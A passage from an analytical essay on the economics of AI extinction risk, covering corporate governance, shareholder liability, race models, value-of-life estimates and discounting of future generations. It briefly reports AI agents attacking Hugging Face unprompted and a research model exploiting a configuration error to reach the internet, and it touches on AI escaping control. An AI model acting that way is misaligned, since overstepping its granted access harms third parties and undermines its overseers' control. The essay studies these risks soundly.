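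The legal form of a public benefit corporation therefore allows caution, but it doesn't specify how much. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance competing interests properly, but the people the company might harm cannot. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it dropped its pledge to pause development. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) points out that the company also gives investors no assurance that it will achieve its purpose.

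Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who help choose the board, is a further safeguard. The trust's single share pays no dividends and cannot be sold, so it gives the trustees no profit from a gamble that makes the shareholders rich. This addresses the convex payoff directly by giving some power to people who don't have one. But their power is limited. The trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis notes that the trustees cannot overrule managers on everyday decisions, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

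Ordinary shareholders have little control either, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. This makes it harder for investors to push the company to take more risk, and equally hard for worried investors to hold it back, so much depends on the founders' judgment.

### Making shareholders pay the shortfall

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for torts, which are wrongs, such as injuries, for which the victim can sue. If a company could not pay its tort damages, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. Limited liability would still apply to loans, because lenders, unlike accident victims, can negotiate over risk.

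Suppose a $2 trillion company caused $16 trillion of harm and could pay only $237 billion. Someone with $2,000 of its shares would owe about $15,800 as their proportion of the rest. Investors would pay less for shares that might expose them to such a bill, so managers would see recklessness lower the share price long before any disaster. Earlier critics of unlimited liability objected that rich shareholders would pay for poor ones. Hansmann and Kraakman avoided this by limiting each shareholder's debt to their own proportion. They also suggested holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that large claims were likely, so that investors could not escape liability by selling just before the lawsuits arrived.

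In 1992, two critics doubted that anyone could collect the money. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that American state courts would often lack authority over shareholders living outside the state. Joseph Grundfest argued that investors would use the market to get around the rule, for example by moving risky shares to people who had few assets or were beyond the reach of American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that federal legislation could solve the first problem and that evasion would be harder than Grundfest supposed.

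California had such a rule until 1931, making shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. Mark Weinstein's *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (2003) found no sign that share prices changed when the state abandoned the rule. This suggests that stock markets can function without limited liability. It could also mean that investors expected to pay very little under the old rule, in which case the rule would have done little to make companies careful.

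Under the proposal, a shareholder with 7 percent of the company, about the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, would owe $1.1 trillion after a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. If that shareholder were itself a company and could not pay, victims would again bear the shortfall unless the rule also made its own shareholders liable. Unlimited liability would make many more people pay for a disaster, but they still could not pay more than their combined wealth.

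## Whether developers' own lives and fortunes make them careful enough

Human extinction would kill the people who run AI companies along with everyone else. Matthew Barnett raised this objection in June 2024, in a comment on Founders Pledge's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for philanthropists. The guide compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Barnett replied that developers share any existential risk, so it is unclear why they would race towards it if they were fully rational and well informed. (He thought ignorance of AI's long-term effects was a bigger danger than bad incentives.)

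AI founders could not escape human extinction the way a factory owner can avoid pollution by living upstream. Limited liability wouldn't shield them either, because it protects only their savings. They therefore have a personal reason to be careful, but it may not make them careful enough.

### One death among eight billion

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* adapts an example from Smith. In it, you are cooking in front of the television when the news reports an earthquake that has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country. Distracted, you cut off the tip of your little finger, then phone your mother. The author's students admit they would tell her about the finger.

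Extinction would hurt founders far more than a lost fingertip, which seems to support Barnett, but selfish founders would buy only as much safety as their own survival is worth to them. If a safety measure cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, it saves eight million lives on average. A founder who cares only about themselves and 19 relatives and friends would count one 400-millionth of that benefit, and would reject the measure if it cost much. Regulators limit how many hours airline pilots may fly, even though pilots share their passengers' fate.

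A founder who cares about just a few deaths will accept too much risk only if they also gain more from success than other people do. Someone who bore one eight-billionth of the loss and received one eight-billionth of the benefit would have the same risk threshold as society, because the ratio of loss to gain would be the same.

### What founders gain from success

Suppose a founder values success at a tenth of the value of the rest of their life, and an ordinary person, who would get better medicine and cheaper goods but no fortune, values it at a hundredth. By the formula for the private threshold, the founder would accept up to a 9.1 percent risk of death (0.1/1.1) and the ordinary person up to 1 percent (0.01/1.01). At a 5 percent risk, the founder would gain on average from deployment, while nearly everyone else would lose.

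Money alone probably doesn't produce a gap that large. At the offering price, the stakes of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth about $21 billion each on average. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) links to a report that the founders received nearly $2 billion in the offering. Someone with a few hundred million dollars in the bank can already buy almost anything they want. Another $20 billion would add little to their life, and it would be worth nothing to them if a catastrophe killed them. A founder who is already rich therefore has less reason to gamble than one who is still trying to become rich.

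Influence is different, because money can't easily replace it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can do more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices if it is in the lead. He wants that influence for the public's sake, but he can have it only if Anthropic keeps up with its rivals. A founder who wanted fame or power would have the same reason to stay ahead.

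Some people also hope that AI will save their own lives. Miller, in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, describes having a stroke at 57 and living with the fear of another. Amodei, who survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Old or ill people have good reason to accept more risk for faster progress. But founders share this reason with the public, since patients everywhere would benefit from the cures.

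### Disasters that founders would survive

Fear of death restrains developers much less when most people would survive the catastrophe. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That could ruin a developer but would be unlikely to kill its founder.

Any given person would probably survive even a disaster that killed millions. A pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill about 80 million people. A 5 percent chance of such a pandemic means four million deaths on average, but it adds only 1 in 2,000 to a founder's own risk of dying, and less if the founder can isolate themselves better than most people.

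Damages can make a company pay for small accidents, and fear of death gives its founder some reason to avoid extinction. Neither does much to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company but leave the founder alive. Precautions against extinction would prevent some of these disasters too, because an AI system that escaped human control could cause either extinction or a smaller disaster. Those precautions would help less against a terrorist who used an obedient model to design a pathogen.

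### When a rival will deploy anyway

A founder who fears extinction might still go ahead if they think somebody else will. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies this reasoning to employees. A researcher who resigns in protest slows the work only to the extent that they were better at it than their replacement.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the same reasoning for two players, which he takes to be the United States and China. They are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. The model has four quantities:

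- V is the value of a safe AGI to the player that deploys it first.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe. (Here π does not stand for profit, as it did in Choi's model.)
- D is the loss that each player suffers if it isn't safe, whichever of them deployed it.

In the simplest version the second player gets nothing. On average, the player that goes first receives

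πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the player that waits receives

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Going first is better than waiting whenever V exceeds I/π.

A player that ignored its rival would deploy only if it expected to come out ahead, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. For the two players together to come out ahead, V must exceed (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, because both suffer the disaster.

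Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $20 trillion. The players will race if AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion. But the first to deploy breaks even only if AGI is worth at least $6.25 trillion, and the two players together break even only if it is worth at least $11.25 trillion. The table shows the results if AGI is worth $5 trillion, and how they change if the disaster costs twice as much.

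| Average result | D = $20 trillion | D = $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | loses $1 trillion | loses $5 trillion |
| Waiting while the rival deploys | loses $4 trillion | loses $8 trillion |
| Both players together, if one deploys | lose $5 trillion | lose $13 trillion |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Each player would rather go first and lose $1 trillion than wait and lose $4 trillion, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between $1.25 trillion and $6.25 trillion the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys even though it expects to lose. Doubling the cost of disaster makes everyone worse off, but going first is still $3 trillion better than waiting. It also widens the suicide region, raising its upper end to $11.25 trillion.

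Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where each side survives if neither attacks, so a more destructive war gives each side a stronger reason to hold back. In his AGI race, the player that waits is exposed to the same disaster as the player that deploys.

Racing also leaves less time to make the system safer. Tan assumes that the chance the system is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research reduces the risk. If λ is 0.2 per year, eight years of research give roughly the 80 percent chance of safety in the example. A ninth year would cut the risk of disaster from about 20 percent to 16.5 percent. That reduction is worth about $1.5 trillion to the two players together, but neither can secure it by waiting alone.

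### Whether the rival really will

Tan's result depends on one player deploying if the other waits. If the rival might instead hold back for good, waiting in the example costs $4 trillion multiplied by the probability that the rival deploys, while going first still costs $1 trillion. Waiting is then better if that probability is below 25 percent. This threshold rises to 62.5 percent if the disaster would cost each player $40 trillion, and to about 96 percent at $400 trillion.

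So the size of the disaster is irrelevant to a selfish player only when the rival is certain to deploy. Otherwise, a worse disaster gives that player more reason to wait, as Barnett would expect. Tan acknowledges a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. But rivals can still slow down after a race has begun, and how likely they are to do so depends on who they are.

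One player's restraint might also change what the other does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how likely the rival is to hold back.

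The result also depends on the assumption that the second player gets nothing. If the slower player in the example received 44 percent of AGI's value, neither would race until AGI was worth about $11.25 trillion, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined. So far, second place has been worth a great deal. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, and several of them earn billions from their models. Tan expects AGI to be different because he thinks the first country to have it would dominate the other economically and militarily.

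The incentive to race grows if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a player believes its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at $20 trillion, waiting now has an expected cost of $6 trillion, so going first is better by $5 trillion instead of $3 trillion. The player would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Doubling D raises the advantage to $7 trillion, so here a larger potential loss strengthens the incentive to race. Both players can believe their own system is safer, although at most one can be right.

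Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk. Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy. He says the company aims to show that responsible practices are possible and get others to copy them, and does not mean to rush out safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules about who pays for harm or shares in the gains. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. This was a mild warning because it did little damage, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in the following months.

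In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

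OpenAI may have paused training because it feared a catastrophe, but it also had ordinary business reasons to do so. Since the Hugging Face attack, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations can sue, complain to regulators or take their business elsewhere. Losing eleven days of training is a small sacrifice to avoid another incident like that, even for a company that cares only about profit.

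Anthropic's longest delay began before the Hugging Face attack. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up something that competitors value highly, though the estimate comes from its own chief executive.

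On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100.

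This delay is better evidence of concern about harm than OpenAI's halt, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it, and Anthropic delayed voluntarily. But the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable possessions, so a purely selfish company would guard them too. The alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as people intend, does more for outsiders.

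A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic to hire. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice when the candidates they had lost told them this. Reputation can therefore make a company bear some of the cost of carelessness. But reputation depends only on what outsiders can see, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had originally planned to start training.

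Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September call for a slowdown came while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company can benefit if everyone slows down, because it keeps its lead. This possible motive fits the September essay, in which the only step Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators employee-level access. It fits the November delay less well, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

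The six weeks probably cost Anthropic fairly little. At its third-quarter rate, the company earns about $8 billion in that time, but it kept selling its existing models and released new versions of two of them on 9 November. It lost the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in six weeks sooner, and some ground to competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 21 months.

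Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors saw no cost in the delay. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Anthropic's new waiting period shows more clearly how competition affects caution. Amodei wants a law that would stop frontier developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. With no such law in force, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, and Amodei calls the shorter one an experiment that the company may extend. But when his rivals did not have to wait too, he chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the one he recommends for all frontier developers, even though his own life was at stake in either case.

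## What a reduction in extinction risk is worth to people alive now

The social threshold depends on L, the loss to everyone in a catastrophe. To value the loss from human extinction, economists start by observing how much people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people pay for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of that cut.

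Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or study what they do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to rely on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

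The value of a statistical life (VSL) is an exchange rate between money and small risks of death, which a government can use to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. It is not the price of any particular person's life. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million, but would not agree to die for that sum and probably could not raise it to be rescued.

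At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year (about $29 trillion). But the money would improve each person's chance of living out their remaining years, perhaps 40 of them. Spread over 20 years, the cost would be $5,000 a year each, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

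### How much risk faster growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In one version, AI permanently raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, unless it kills everyone at the start. Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction at which people would still gain on average.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 it adds a quarter as much.

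| Coefficient | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the ordinary death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 93.4 percent | 57.2 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29.0 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, which is roughly what a $10 million VSL implies. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year of life today then scores 6, death scores 0 and a year of unlimited consumption scores 7. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, they would be risking 6 to gain 1, so the threshold would be 1/7, or 14.3 percent. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the threshold to 7.1 percent. Under log utility the score has no upper limit, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble, an implication Jones finds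 unappealing.

Longer lives don't run into diminishing returns in the same way. If AI halved the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. People would be risking years of life to gain more years of life. Jones's formula, with a coefficient of 2, implies that halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI brought no extra growth.

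(Jones also counts people born later, but the same arithmetic describes a selfish person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year.)

In a simpler version, the total risk grows for as long as people use the AI. Each year of use adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. At first, people consider that risk as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so they use the AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable, and they stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Under log utility this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, they stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is as bad as losing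 12 percent of consumption from the start, which is more than the gain, so people should not use the AI at all, even under log utility.

People in surveys seem more cautious than Jones's models imply they should be. At a coefficient of 2, Jones's formula would justify a risk of almost 9 percent for 20 extra years of life, but half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1 percent risk for the same 20 years plus a solution to climate change. Either people dislike extinction risk much more than their spending on their own safety suggests, or they answer hypothetical questions about it badly.

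The thresholds in the table also compare having AI now with never having it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. At a coefficient of 2, people lose so little from a one-year delay that it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or by about 0.7 points if AI would halve the death rate. A 4 percent risk could therefore be worth taking if the alternative were never having AI, but not if another year of work would reduce the risk to 3 percent.

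### Much lower thresholds

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)* and mostly find far less risk acceptable. In one example, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the coefficient is 1.5 and each year counts 3 percent less than the one before. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 percent, but its table gives 0.0028 as a proportion.) The limit is about 1 in 87,000 at a coefficient of 2 and 45 percent under log utility.

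Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because he chose his scale for valuing life to match the value of a statistical life (VSL), and they did not. Their results at a coefficient of 1.5 imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, so growth can add very little to well-being. That would correspond to a VSL of about $700 million. Jones's thresholds fit the evidence on small risks better.

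With the same inputs, Growiec and Prettner find that even certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after that date makes up only 0.28 percent of the value of the future.

They also warn that the few people who decide whether to deploy AI, such as chief executives, may be unusually willing to take risks. If a chief executive had a coefficient of 1 and the public had a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures for faster growth would give the executive a threshold of 35 percent and the public a threshold of 4.9 percent. The executive would then accept too much risk for the public even if both had the same to gain and lose.

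### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He starts with COVID-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate that he puts at around 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk might be worthwhile.

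Jones does not rely heavily on this comparison, which has an obvious weakness. The 0.3 percent is the death rate that remained after people took precautions, not the risk that the precautions removed. The 4 percent is also not a measure of the most that people would have paid. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues calculated that avoiding a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent would have been worth 28 percent of GDP.

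His model of AI risk starts from these assumptions:

- Without safety spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

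With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $290 billion a year, in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and zero in 33.1 percent.

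Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Under the original assumptions, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety by Jones's approximation. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would buy 30 cents' worth. If the risk stayed at 1 percent but spending were one-fifth as effective, it would buy 60 cents' worth.

Spending 1 percent of GDP would be justified in 65 percent of the combinations of parameter values Jones tried, but this is not the probability that it is justified, because he chose the ranges. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. The effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain as the risk, since nobody has tried to spend $290 billion a year on AI safety.

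### A cost-benefit test for governments

Shulman and Thornley apply standard government cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these within a decade. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

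That cut would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass the test even if it counted only the benefits to them. With the department's main VSL, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

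The 0.1-point cut is a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would break even at about 0.06 points, so a modest overestimate could mean the programme isn't worth its cost. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. That part would be worth $10 billion on its own if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, a much smaller reduction than the whole programme needs to break even.

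### Where the VSL breaks down

Wage studies and surveys measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times as large, and people cannot keep paying the same rate as risks grow, because they run out of money. The table applies Jones's scoring, with a coefficient of 2, to someone facing an immediate risk of death. The amounts are percentages of the person's yearly consumption, paid each year for the rest of their life.

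| Risk of death | Value at the small-risk rate | Most they would give up to avoid it | Least extra they would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 percent | 5.7 percent | 6.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 60 percent | 37.5 percent | 200 percent |
| 50 percent | 300 percent | 75 percent | no amount is enough |

The three amounts are close at 1 percent, so the $34 trillion is a reasonable estimate if the VSL itself is right, but they are far apart at 10 percent. Above 14.3 percent, no increase in consumption would make up for the risk.

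This complicates Coase's argument about bargaining. In the river example, the law determined only who paid for the filter. When the risk of death is large, the law also affects the value placed on avoiding it. If developers have a right to impose the risk, the public can offer them only what it can afford in exchange for stopping. A public with a right to safety can demand far more than that to accept the risk, or refuse any offer.

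Willingness to pay also depends on income. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, someone with a sixth of the average American income has a VSL of about $1.7 million instead of $10 million. Their VSL is lower because they have less money to spend on staying alive, not because they value being alive less. A single average also hides a possible disagreement between rich and poor people. Jones points out that poor people might accept more extinction risk than rich people in return for growth, because extra consumption would do more for them.

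A worker who takes a dangerous job also expects family and friends to survive if the job proves fatal. Extinction would kill them too, and wages for dangerous work do not measure what people would pay to prevent that. This is a reason to think the $34 trillion figure is too low.

### Losses without a limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, challenged the practice of multiplying losses by their probabilities. If each disaster on a list is twice as bad as the one before and half as likely, every disaster adds the same amount to the average loss, so an endless list makes the average loss infinite. Weitzman argued that unprecedented dangers can have "fat tails", which means that the probability of worse outcomes falls too slowly to keep the average finite, because people have too little experience of such dangers to rule out the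 extremes. His "dismal theorem" implies that cost-benefit analysis could then justify giving up almost everything to reduce the danger.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including very fat tails, strong risk aversion and a society that cannot learn about the danger and act in time. Robert Pindyck argued that the infinite result disappears if an extra dollar has only a finite value to people who have lost nearly everything. Weitzman accepted that limiting the loss, using something like a VSL, would make the average finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the form he had given them.

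Extinction would cause a limited loss to people alive now, because each of them can lose only one life. Jones's models assign death a value of zero and allow nothing worse, so the average loss is finite and the remaining question is how likely extinction is. Weitzman's problem of an infinite average loss would return if AI could leave people in conditions worse than death, with no limit on how bad those conditions could be.

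### What the figures imply for L

If avoiding a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion to Americans, then L is $3,400 trillion for them alone, 34 times the $100 trillion in the earlier hypothetical. For all eight billion people, L would be $80,000 trillion at the American VSL, or about $13,000 trillion if the VSL rises in proportion to income and the average person has a sixth of the average American income. These sums are useful only for pricing small risks, because nobody could pay them to avoid certain extinction. A 0.1 percent risk, for example, would cost Americans about $3.4 trillion.

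The developer in the hypothetical case gained $12 billion from cutting the risk by one percentage point. If the catastrophe were extinction, the same cut would be worth $34 trillion to Americans alone, about 2,800 times as much. If the true value of a statistical life were only $1 million, the cut would still be worth about 280 times as much to them as to the developer.

The social threshold also depends on B, the benefit to everyone. Permanent growth of 10 percent a year would be worth far more than the earlier benefit of $5 trillion, so setting that $5 trillion against an L of $3,400 trillion would give too low a threshold, 0.15 percent. Jones avoids this by measuring the gain and the loss on the same scale. His thresholds for faster growth imply that L is about twice B under log utility, 19 times B at a coefficient of 2 and 52 times B at a coefficient of 3.

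Errors in the VSL affect these thresholds less than assumptions about AI's effect on the ordinary death rate do. At a coefficient of 2, halving the VSL would raise the threshold from 4.9 percent to 8.7 percent, while assuming that AI will halve the ordinary death rate would raise it to 29 percent.

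## Why future generations are left out of the decision

The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley mostly value the lives of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, and those people have no way to influence a developer's decision.

Markets give people some reason to provide for those not yet born. A landowner may plant oaks that take a century to mature, because a younger buyer will pay for the half-grown wood and expect to sell it in turn. Nobody can sell protection from extinction like this, because it covers everyone, including people who pay nothing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) points out that future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for slightly more caution if they could. Even if a world government acted for everyone alive, those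 people would receive only a small part of the benefit of its precautions, and the rest would go to future generations.

Courts can't make up for future generations' lack of a say in the decision if AI causes extinction. If buried nuclear waste leaks in 2200, the people it poisons may be able to sue. But people who never exist because of extinction can never sue or vote.

### How much would be lost

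In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one another 80 million. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war. Multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life gives the same answer, since it makes that difference 99 times as large as the other. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. (If they couldn't, the two wars would be almost equally bad.)

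Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10^16 lives, or more than a million for each person alive now. His larger estimates assume technology that does not exist yet. He gets 10^34 years of human life if people settle other star systems, and 10^52 lives if computers can run human minds.

Some arguments for preserving the future don't involve counting lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art, the search for a fairer society and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, however many people would otherwise have lived. But James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

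### What a later life counts for today

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of r, a life that begins t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)^t of a life today. Bostrom's 10^16 lives equal 10 million births a year for a billion years, so their total value depends on the rate as follows.

| Discount rate per year | One life a century from now | All 10^16 future lives |
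|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 10 million billion |
| 0.1 percent | 0.90 | 10 billion |
| 1 percent | 0.37 | 1 billion |
| 3 percent | 0.05 | 330 million |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, all future generations together count for an eighth as much as the eight billion people alive now. Nearly all of that weight comes from people living in the next few centuries, so whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion barely changes the total.

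Whether such a discount rate is reasonable depends on the reason for it. One reason for giving future welfare less weight is simply that it comes later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). A person who dies in 2126 loses as much as one who dies in 2026. The usual reply is that people do discount the future when they save and invest, and that a generation that gave equal weight to all later ones might have to sacrifice almost everything for them.

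A second reason to discount future lives is that humanity may die out from some other cause first. Discounting for that risk treats later lives as less likely to exist but no less valuable, so Ramsey's objection doesn't apply. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 percent over a century. At that rate the future still counts for 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

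In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out the discount rate that the risk of death alone would justify. A selfish person should discount the future by their own chance of dying each year plus the chance of extinction, because either would stop them enjoying anything later. A family that cares equally about all its generations, and replaces each member who dies, should discount only by the chance of extinction, because extinction would leave no descendants to replace the dead.

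The paradox in the title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient, and so have less reason to spend money on preventing it. If the risk from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and cutting a one-off risk from AI by one percentage point saves 10 years on average. If the risk from other causes is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last only about 100 more years, and the same cut saves only one year. This weakens the case for reducing AI risk only if the other dangers persist. Precautions that permanently halved the 1 percent annual risk would double the time humanity can expect to last.

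### Doubts about counting future lives

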